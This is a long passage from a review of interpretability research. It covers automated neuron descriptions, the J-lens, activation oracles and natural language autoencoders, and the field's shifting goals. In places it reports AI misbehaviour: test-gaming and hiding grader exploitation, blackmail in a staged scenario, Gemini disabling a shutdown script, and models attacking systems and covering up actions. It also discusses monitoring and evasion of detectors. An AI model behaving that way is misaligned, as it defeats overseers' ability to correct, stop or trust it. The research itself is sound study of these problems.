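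Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the procedure by generating 25 descriptions for each neuron and keeping the one with the best score. Choosing among candidates can matter a lot, since five descriptions of one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best was that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". The team, at the research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in the model. In a sample, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human-written ones. The comparison somewhat favors the automated descriptions, because the team had selected them by the same kind of score.

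### What a good score can hide

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives an example of a wrong description with a perfect score. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its description says "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly and five random ones, so the mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

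The paper therefore tested each description on sentences written to fit it, instead of relying on such sentences to occur by chance. The test included 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that fit its description, and the description covered only half of the sentences on which the neuron fired.

Weak activations cause similar trouble. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The strongest activations often looked clean, but the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, were much noisier. They also checked 50 descriptions from Delphi, a widely used tool from the research group EleutherAI, and judged that 19 failed. Seven of the 19 described the text that activates a latent, even though the latent's main role seemed to be predicting the next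 token.

A description of when a neuron fires doesn't tell us what the neuron does. OpenAI's own example is a neuron that fires on periods, which could be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences. One can test for an effect by replacing the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predictions) / (change in output with the neuron's average)

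If replacing the activations with their average changes the output by 0.010 and replacing them with the predictions changes it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. OpenAI mostly relied on correlation because this test takes a lot of compute, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. Even a high ablation score only shows that the description predicts the activations that affect the output, not what the model uses them for.

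*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested that more directly. For a neuron described as responding to years, it ran prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's value with the one it takes for a different year, to see whether the answer changed. It found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. But a single neuron rarely has much effect by itself, so this doesn't prove the descriptions wrong. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later introduced a score based on interventions that takes less compute and can explain some latents that other scores miss.

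Careful descriptions can score worse on the usual tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers describe 27 latents after testing prompts and amplifying the latents. A model then used the descriptions to judge which sentences activate each latent. It was right 58% of the time with the researchers' descriptions and 85% with Delphi's automated ones. For one latent, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while a human description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

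### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can choose its own experiments instead of reading a fixed set of excerpts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built one that writes 12 prompts that should activate a latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them, and revises its description up to four times. The initial description of one latent concerned knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the experiments showed that the latent responds to informal French.

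A revised description ranked first on seven measures combined for 64% of latents when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. A high percentage doesn't by itself show that revision helps, because the original description is ranked against as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time.

Part of the same system also searched a sparse model for neurons that distinguish kinds of Python code. It found two of the four neurons that OpenAI's researchers had linked to closing strings, and the analysis took under two minutes instead of about a day. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had supplied prompts sorted into categories, including single- and double-quoted strings, so the system didn't have to discover that this distinction mattered.

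Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did no better than Delphi, averaging 82% against 84%. In one run, it tested four theories about a latent and then rephrased its description 45 times to gain 2%. It rarely used its tool for amplifying latents, because what it learned that way didn't raise the score. Some units may also have no good single description. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to sort a neuron's activations into groups and describe each group separately.

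Circuits are harder to explain, and their explanations are harder to check. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the second problem by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. The agent received the location of each circuit and had to work out what its components did. With the best of four underlying models, it chose the correct label from five possible roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Its written descriptions were less accurate, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale where a partly correct answer counts as 0.5. The three commercial models cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit, which had about two components on average.

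The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. In a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one. The Claude agent first guessed that one attention head carried the third number to the end of the prompt, but ablating the head had no effect. The agent then tested whether the head was a backup, and accuracy fell when it ablated the head together with two others. The same kind of self-repair made the indirect-object circuit hard to define.

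*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's answers with six published circuit analyses. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, but it matched the components' published roles about as well as a model that saw one fixed set of results. The published roles were an unreliable standard. One attention head that researchers had labeled as attending to the previous token gave that token the most weight in only 42% of 150 texts.

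Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't rely on a human answer. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the agent grouped heads better than chance but, on average, worse than the human experts on all five tasks.

Stronger models have come out since these studies, so the success rates probably understate what agents can do now. Better models should write fewer broken experiments, but they won't necessarily write better descriptions if wrong descriptions still get high scores.

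### The price of describing everything

EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Choi and colleagues put their cost at about $0.046 per neuron, or $21,000 for all of Llama 3.1 8B.

We can estimate the number of neurons in a much larger model from its number of weights. A SwiGLU neuron has three weights for every entry in the residual stream. If the residual stream has 8,000 entries, each neuron has 24,000 weights, so a model with a trillion weights, nearly all in MLPs, has about 42 million neurons. A dictionary that covers very rare concepts could need about a billion latents.

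| Method | Cost per unit | Llama 3.1 8B (458,752 neurons) | 42 million neurons | A billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description, Llama 3.1 (EleutherAI) | $0.0009 | $400 | $36,000 | $870,000 |
| Agent, GPT-4o mini (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | $0.006 | $2,800 | $250,000 | $6 million |
| Best of 25 descriptions (Choi and colleagues) | $0.046 | $21,000 | $1.9 million | $46 million |
| Agent, GPT-5.4, projected (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | $0.12 | $57,000 | $5.2 million | $124 million |
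| Agent with more tools (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | $0.39–$1.70 | $180,000–$780,000 | $16–71 million | $390 million–$1.7 billion |

These totals are based on a constant cost per unit as models grow, and they exclude the cost of training a dictionary and running the large model to collect activations. They also don't account for changes in the quality of the descriptions. In OpenAI's tests, scores fell sharply as the explained model grew, so an equally good description of a larger model's neuron might cost more. Even so, a company that can afford to train a trillion-weight model could probably afford to describe all its neurons.

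### From descriptions to an explanation

Automated descriptions are less useful if their errors accumulate. Even if 90% are right, a circuit with 20 parts will usually have at least one wrong description. If tests catch three quarters of the wrong descriptions and an agent corrects them, 97.5% are right, and the chance that all 20 are right rises from 12% to 60%. But this only works if the tests can detect the errors. For example, scoring a description on the same strong activations again won't reveal a mistake about weak ones.

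An agent can also reach the right overall conclusion while getting some of the parts wrong. In Khan and colleagues' study, Gemini correctly identified what 83% of the circuits compute, but its descriptions of their components were much less accurate. The 83% is only mildly reassuring, because the agent also saw examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs and could sometimes guess the task from them. When the researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, it inferred the task in four cases without loading the model.

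Even accurate descriptions of every neuron would leave out how the neurons interact. The 42 million neurons form nearly 900 trillion pairs. Describing every pair would cost about $750 billion at the lowest price in the table, and many behaviors depend on more than two neurons. The best reply is that researchers don't need descriptions of most pairs. Choi and colleagues use their neuron descriptions as an index, so a researcher can look up the neurons involved in a puzzling answer and experiment only on those. This works well for explaining a behavior someone has noticed, but it helps less in ruling out one nobody has seen, because the important interaction may be between neurons whose descriptions look harmless.

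An automated researcher may also be as opaque as the model it studies. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could recite the published indirect-object circuit head by head. But it never mentioned recognizing the task while analyzing that circuit, so someone reading its reasoning could have thought it had discovered the circuit rather than remembered it.

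But researchers can check an explainer's claims without understanding the explainer. For example, they can test the claim that a head carries the second number to the end of the prompt by ablating that head. Haklay and colleagues also mixed shuffled results into the agent's experimental results. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. The explainer doesn't have to be a frontier model, either. Choi and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter explainer that outscored their fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini.

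These replies are convincing for a single claim. They are less convincing when one agent chooses the experiments, writes the code and summarizes the results for millions of parts, because people can repeat only a small sample of the experiments. Claude Code intervened on the model in 15 of the 31 cases, and it could have explained the others just as confidently.

### Compute and understanding

In *You and your research agent*, Goodfire expects interpretability to develop "scaling laws", so that using more compute would make models more interpretable by a predictable amount. Choi and colleagues have already found a similar pattern for descriptions. Their best score rises along a smooth power law as they generate more candidate descriptions. Human reading time therefore no longer limits how many parts researchers can describe, and that limit was a large part of the scaling problem.

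However, the power law predicts a score, and higher scores don't always mean better explanations. Atkinson and Feucht conclude that the hardest problems are conceptual, because nobody knows which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take. An agent can describe every latent in a dictionary even if the latents don't match the model's features. Agents could help choose the units by describing one model's neurons, latents and weight components, then testing how well each set of descriptions predicts the model's behavior on new text. People would still have to decide which predictions count, and the agents would then optimize for those predictions.

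## Can behavior be explained without explaining every part?

Researchers may not need to describe millions of parts if a coarser description predicts the same behavior. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a sealed gas tank from its temperature without tracking any molecules. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed several tools that turn a model's activations into words, skipping neurons and latents. The Jacobian lens does this with a formula, while activation oracles and natural language autoencoders use a second language model.

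### A direction for every word

Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Shone and Dunlap later used it to read what neurons add. The lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. For small changes, a table of numbers called the Jacobian describes the effect. The researchers averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

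J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream after layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding W_U gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along the direction for "spider" tends to make the model say "spider" at some point. To read an activation h, researchers compute

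scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and list the words with the highest scores.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. For example, a change might raise the later score for "spider" by 0.4 in one context and 0.6 in another, but raise the score for "the" by 2 in the first and lower it by 2 in the second. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens associates the change only with "spider". An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to middle layers without this correction. Its results agree with the J-lens's in the last layers but are much harder to read in early ones.

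Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has entries, combinations of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by adding a small number of them, usually at most 25, with positive strengths. This resembles a sparse dictionary, but its directions come from a formula and each one already has a name. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in activations.

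The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives the example of "ERROR" appearing as Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. The researchers compare the J-space with theories of consciousness, but readers can judge the experiments without that comparison.

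### Swapping a spider for an ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the model never outputs the word. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation of 5 × spider + 1 × ant + everything else would become 1 × spider + 5 × ant + everything else. The model then completed the sentence with "6".

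They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, with a random replacement of the same kind each time. The expected new answer became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of "8".

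Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. The researchers represented each unspoken concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, without using the lens. They then split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space, the remainder's figure fell to 6%. Explained variance, the usual measure of a dictionary's coverage, would have badly understated the importance of the J-space part.

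The same swap can also work for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly active in the lens. Some concepts seem to have one representation that many computations share, but this is far from a general rule.

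### What bypasses the J-space

Much of Sonnet 4.5's behavior doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The result was even clearer for counting characters. While the model was breaking lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model must therefore track line length outside the J-space when it breaks lines, perhaps on a curve like the one researchers had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

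The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and summaries and translations became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected.

The researchers call the surviving abilities "automatic", but they can't reliably predict which tasks will need the J-space and don't know what causes a concept to enter it. The lens also has a limited vocabulary, with directions for "prompt" and "injection" but no single direction for "prompt injection". When it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the three are related.

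### Asking a second model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, so it isn't limited to single words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added an activation v to its residual stream h at each one:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This scales v to the size of the stream it joins. They then fine-tuned the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions another model had received, such as what tone it was using; yes-or-no questions about a text; and requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

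An oracle can do well on such examples by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that, a problem researchers call text inversion. The main tests therefore included questions whose answers weren't in the text. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tests of this kind, although they had never been trained on activations from specially altered models.

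Oracles often give answers that are only guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but it left an answer for only 19% of the cases. This filter can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

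Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on a set of narrow tasks and found that the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. So when researchers have labeled examples of what they want to detect, an oracle may add little. Its advantage is that researchers can ask it about things they have no labels for.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

A natural language autoencoder needs neither labels nor questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a short English description. The second, the reconstructor R, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimizes

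L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The method works like a sparse autoencoder that uses English instead of latents. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, receiving a higher reward when its descriptions lead to better reconstructions. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

This formula doesn't require descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers started both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the words' ordinary meaning.

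### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

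The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found matching data.

The result is impressive because the prediction was specific and a search of the data could have contradicted it. But it doesn't confirm every detail of the descriptions. The references to Russian could reflect a belief about the user or only preparation for a Russian reply, and the faulty data could have produced either. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the problem.

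The researchers also ran a controlled test on a model that had learned to exploit known biases in its grader and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with the autoencoder could identify the underlying cause without access to the training data, while adding a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. However, the result depended on the layer, as the output of an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not the grader.

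### Catching a fluent mistake

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

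A false detail can survive training because it helps the reconstructor. If the name of a Korean king reliably leads the reconstructor to an activation about Korean history, the verbalizer is rewarded for mentioning the king even when the text doesn't. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue on similar grounds in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it is right about what the activation does.

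Training on reconstruction can also reward two different descriptions equally. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits −0.5 four fifths of the time and 2 the rest. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training signal to distinguish such cases, which curbed the growth of unsupported details. They had found that these details increased with ordinary training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

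Claims about what a model believes are harder to check, because the text doesn't contain the answer. One test is to edit the description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme changed the rhyme about half the time. This shows the edited content can affect the output, but it doesn't prove the original description was correct.

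The same difficulty arises when researchers ask whether a model knows it is being tested. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer such descriptions when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might only track how artificial a prompt looks. A J-lens experiment shows that representations related to artificiality affect behavior. When researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5, its attempts at blackmail in a staged scenario rose from none in 180 trials to 13.

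### When is a coarse description enough?

Temperature is useful because the details it leaves out usually don't matter. Two tanks with the same volume, amount of gas and temperature have almost the same pressure, however their molecules are arranged. Similarly, a list of J-space contents would be a sufficient description if changing everything else in the model didn't affect its behavior. The J-space comes fairly close to meeting this standard on two-step questions, but not on line breaks, where the information that matters lies outside it.

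A partial description of this kind could still count as convergence. The J-lens works on several Claude models, and once researchers have computed the table for a layer, each reading takes little more than one multiplication. Natural language autoencoders are more expressive but require much more computation. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean writing about five million tokens.

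Critics have good reason to worry about behavior that these tools miss. The J-lens researchers accept that a harmful habit could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger even when other methods can detect it. They say linear probes might also detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, so an autoencoder may not always be necessary.

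These tools also don't show the steps of a computation. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles trade mechanistic understanding for a simpler interface. In one test, Opus 4.6 reported 491 for a sum although a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested the model was using an answer it had worked out earlier, but the researchers needed an attribution graph to trace how the model came to report that answer instead of the tool's.

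*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions add information beyond the text itself. The small model Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language or a book's period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, using only the text, did much better than Qwen. Longer training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions less informative about a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description.

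The most important test of such tools for the main question is whether they help predict what a model will do. Bazzani and Mossing report that when Karvonen and others tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behavior, several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. If so, researchers would still need to understand the weights to predict behavior on inputs they haven't tried.

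## What do research groups now think is achievable?

Many researchers who now build tools that produce coarse descriptions of models once hoped to explain whole models. Their published expectations changed a great deal between April 2025 and December 2026, though not always because the problem seemed harder than before.

### Optimism and doubt in early 2025

The most hopeful forecast came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as an MRI scan does in medicine. Because he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, the 2027 goal seems to reflect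 when the tools would be needed more than how fast the research was moving.

Amodei's confidence rested on recent circuits, such as the one that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and on an exercise in which one Anthropic team hid a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. Neither result required a complete catalogue of the model's parts, and Amodei acknowledged that the catalogue was far from complete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If the total were a billion, Anthropic would have found about 3% of them, or closer to 1% counting only the 12 million or so live latents.

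A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the whole approach was probably a mistake. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so explaining the model means compressing it by a factor of about a billion. If such a short explanation captured the model's behavior, they reason, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

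This is a convincing argument against an explanation that is both complete and short enough to hold in mind, but Amodei's diagnostic scan doesn't need such an explanation. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a scan could also miss a problem that rarely arises.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Such analysis is now faster, since a trained person can often get the overall picture from an attribution graph in an hour or two. But small changes in format are still a problem, as the circuits for reworded versions of the indirect-object task show. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists start from weather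 systems rather than molecules.

Researchers in the field were aware of such doubts. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) called the period "an awkward time", when success stories were multiplying but many outsiders remained skeptical or dismissive. Potts wrote this for a meeting Goodfire and Anthropic organized on the field's next five years.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

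By September 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, had joined the doubters. Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him on the podcast *80,000 Hours* by reporting that Nanda now thought the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". On December 1, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering.

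They proposed to organize research around proxy tasks instead. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers have for future ones. Their main example came from Anthropic's usual alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior on these tests fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. The long-term goal is to stop models from acting differently during tests, and the proxy task was to stop Sonnet 4.5 from doing so.

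Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a model act less as if it were being tested by subtracting a steering vector from its activations. The vector was the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, for example one that sounds like a test and one that sounds like real use. Subtracting it raised the rate of misaligned behavior to about 8%. The team did this without knowing how the model recognizes tests, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than the simple vector.

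DeepMind's team concludes that partial understanding can be enough. But they also report that several other vectors stopped the model from saying it was being tested without making it blackmail anyone. Without knowing the mechanism, it is hard to tell which vector shows how the model would behave in real use, or whether a vector adds misbehavior of its own. The team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty, and a fuller explanation of the model would help with it.

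Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. While working through a list of math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion over whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team therefore recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only when those fail.

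On reverse engineering, they write that near-complete explanations "still feel far out of reach", for five reasons:

- superposition, especially when it extends across layers
- the growing use of long outputs, conversations and software tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complex
- dictionary error, which "shows no signs of going away"
- self-repair, which makes the results of ablations hard to interpret
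- the cost of models built to be interpretable, which shows no sign of falling far enough for the largest models

They add that they "can't rule out" success with more time and investment, and that other researchers should not necessarily stop.

Their objection is also about how to measure progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on lowering the error for a given number of active latents. In hindsight, they could not say what a lower but still nonzero error meant. They learned more from testing whether latents could detect harmful prompts, though the results were disappointing. They now want to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks, too.

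Readers disagreed about the announcement. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up", and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its payoff within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. A longtime critic of the field called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

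### The case for continuing

Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the full aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as a personal view. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment reveals a little and the overall picture can be misleading. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a real debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

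As evidence of progress, Gao compares OpenAI's sparse models with the 2022 indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the sparse models were newly trained to be interpretable. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The next target would be an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Building one might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

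Gao is not much more confident than DeepMind's team that the full aim is achievable, and concedes that it "might not even be possible". They disagree more about what counts as progress. Gao would count better scores on strict tests of faithfulness as progress, even if the explanations have no use yet. DeepMind's team doubts that such scores mean much until someone can use the explanations.

A commenter on Gao's essay adds a reason to expect pragmatic methods to stop working. Training a model against a detector rewards the model for hiding whatever the detector looks for. An explanation of the mechanism might be harder to evade, and would let developers correct the cause directly. The commenter would call a line of research promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

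Goodfire is considerably more confident. In its *On optimism for interpretability*, the writer is sure that people can build the tools to make frontier models understandable, but not that they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire's aim differs somewhat from the one DeepMind's team gave up, because *Intentional design* describes using interpretability to steer training, and a developer who controls training might be able to make a model easier to explain.

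In October 2026, Cammarata gave a further reason for optimism, writing that the field's outlook "may be far better than I'd feared". Readable neurons would remove much of DeepMind's first obstacle, superposition, and researchers could avoid dictionary error by not using dictionaries. But self-repair would be just as hard to deal with, and readable neurons wouldn't help researchers much in understanding a model that spends hours using software tools.

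### Anthropic changes its priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had turned away from full reverse engineering. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved toward research "likely to impact AI safety work either immediately or in the medium term", which means within about 18 months.

Lindsey's general reason is that "interpretability is needed for present-day safety work", including monitoring. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's output and written reasoning, but they may catch fewer as "more of the model's thinking takes place internally without being verbalized". Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes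 that this "increases the urgency of improving, evaluating, and deploying white-box monitoring techniques", which inspect activations. This shift also weakens the case for the simplest methods, such as reading what a model wrote, which is how DeepMind's team solved the shutdown puzzle with Gemini.

Another part is investigating why models misbehave. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and Lindsey sees "a growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication" about such incidents. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

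These reasons all concern urgency, and they would hold even if the team were certain that it could fully decompose a model in 20 years. The team is also pursuing "new research directions that characterize model cognition at different levels of abstraction", and this part of the change is more relevant to feasibility. It may mean that the team's members no longer think small components are the best level at which to explain a model, but they could also prefer coarser descriptions simply because those are quicker to obtain.

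In the update, the team still describes monitoring activations as something to improve and evaluate. It therefore presumably doesn't believe that interpretability can already detect most problems reliably, which is Amodei's goal for 2027, now only weeks away.

### Six programs with different aims

By late 2026, pragmatic and ambitious were only two of the available programs. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations and rate each on several points:

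| Orientation | Main aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety interventions without full understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explaining how mechanisms form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling behavior through training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
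| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Discovery by automated systems | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Only the ambitious program is rated high for robustness to deception, but that rating seems to describe what the program would offer if it succeeded. Its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

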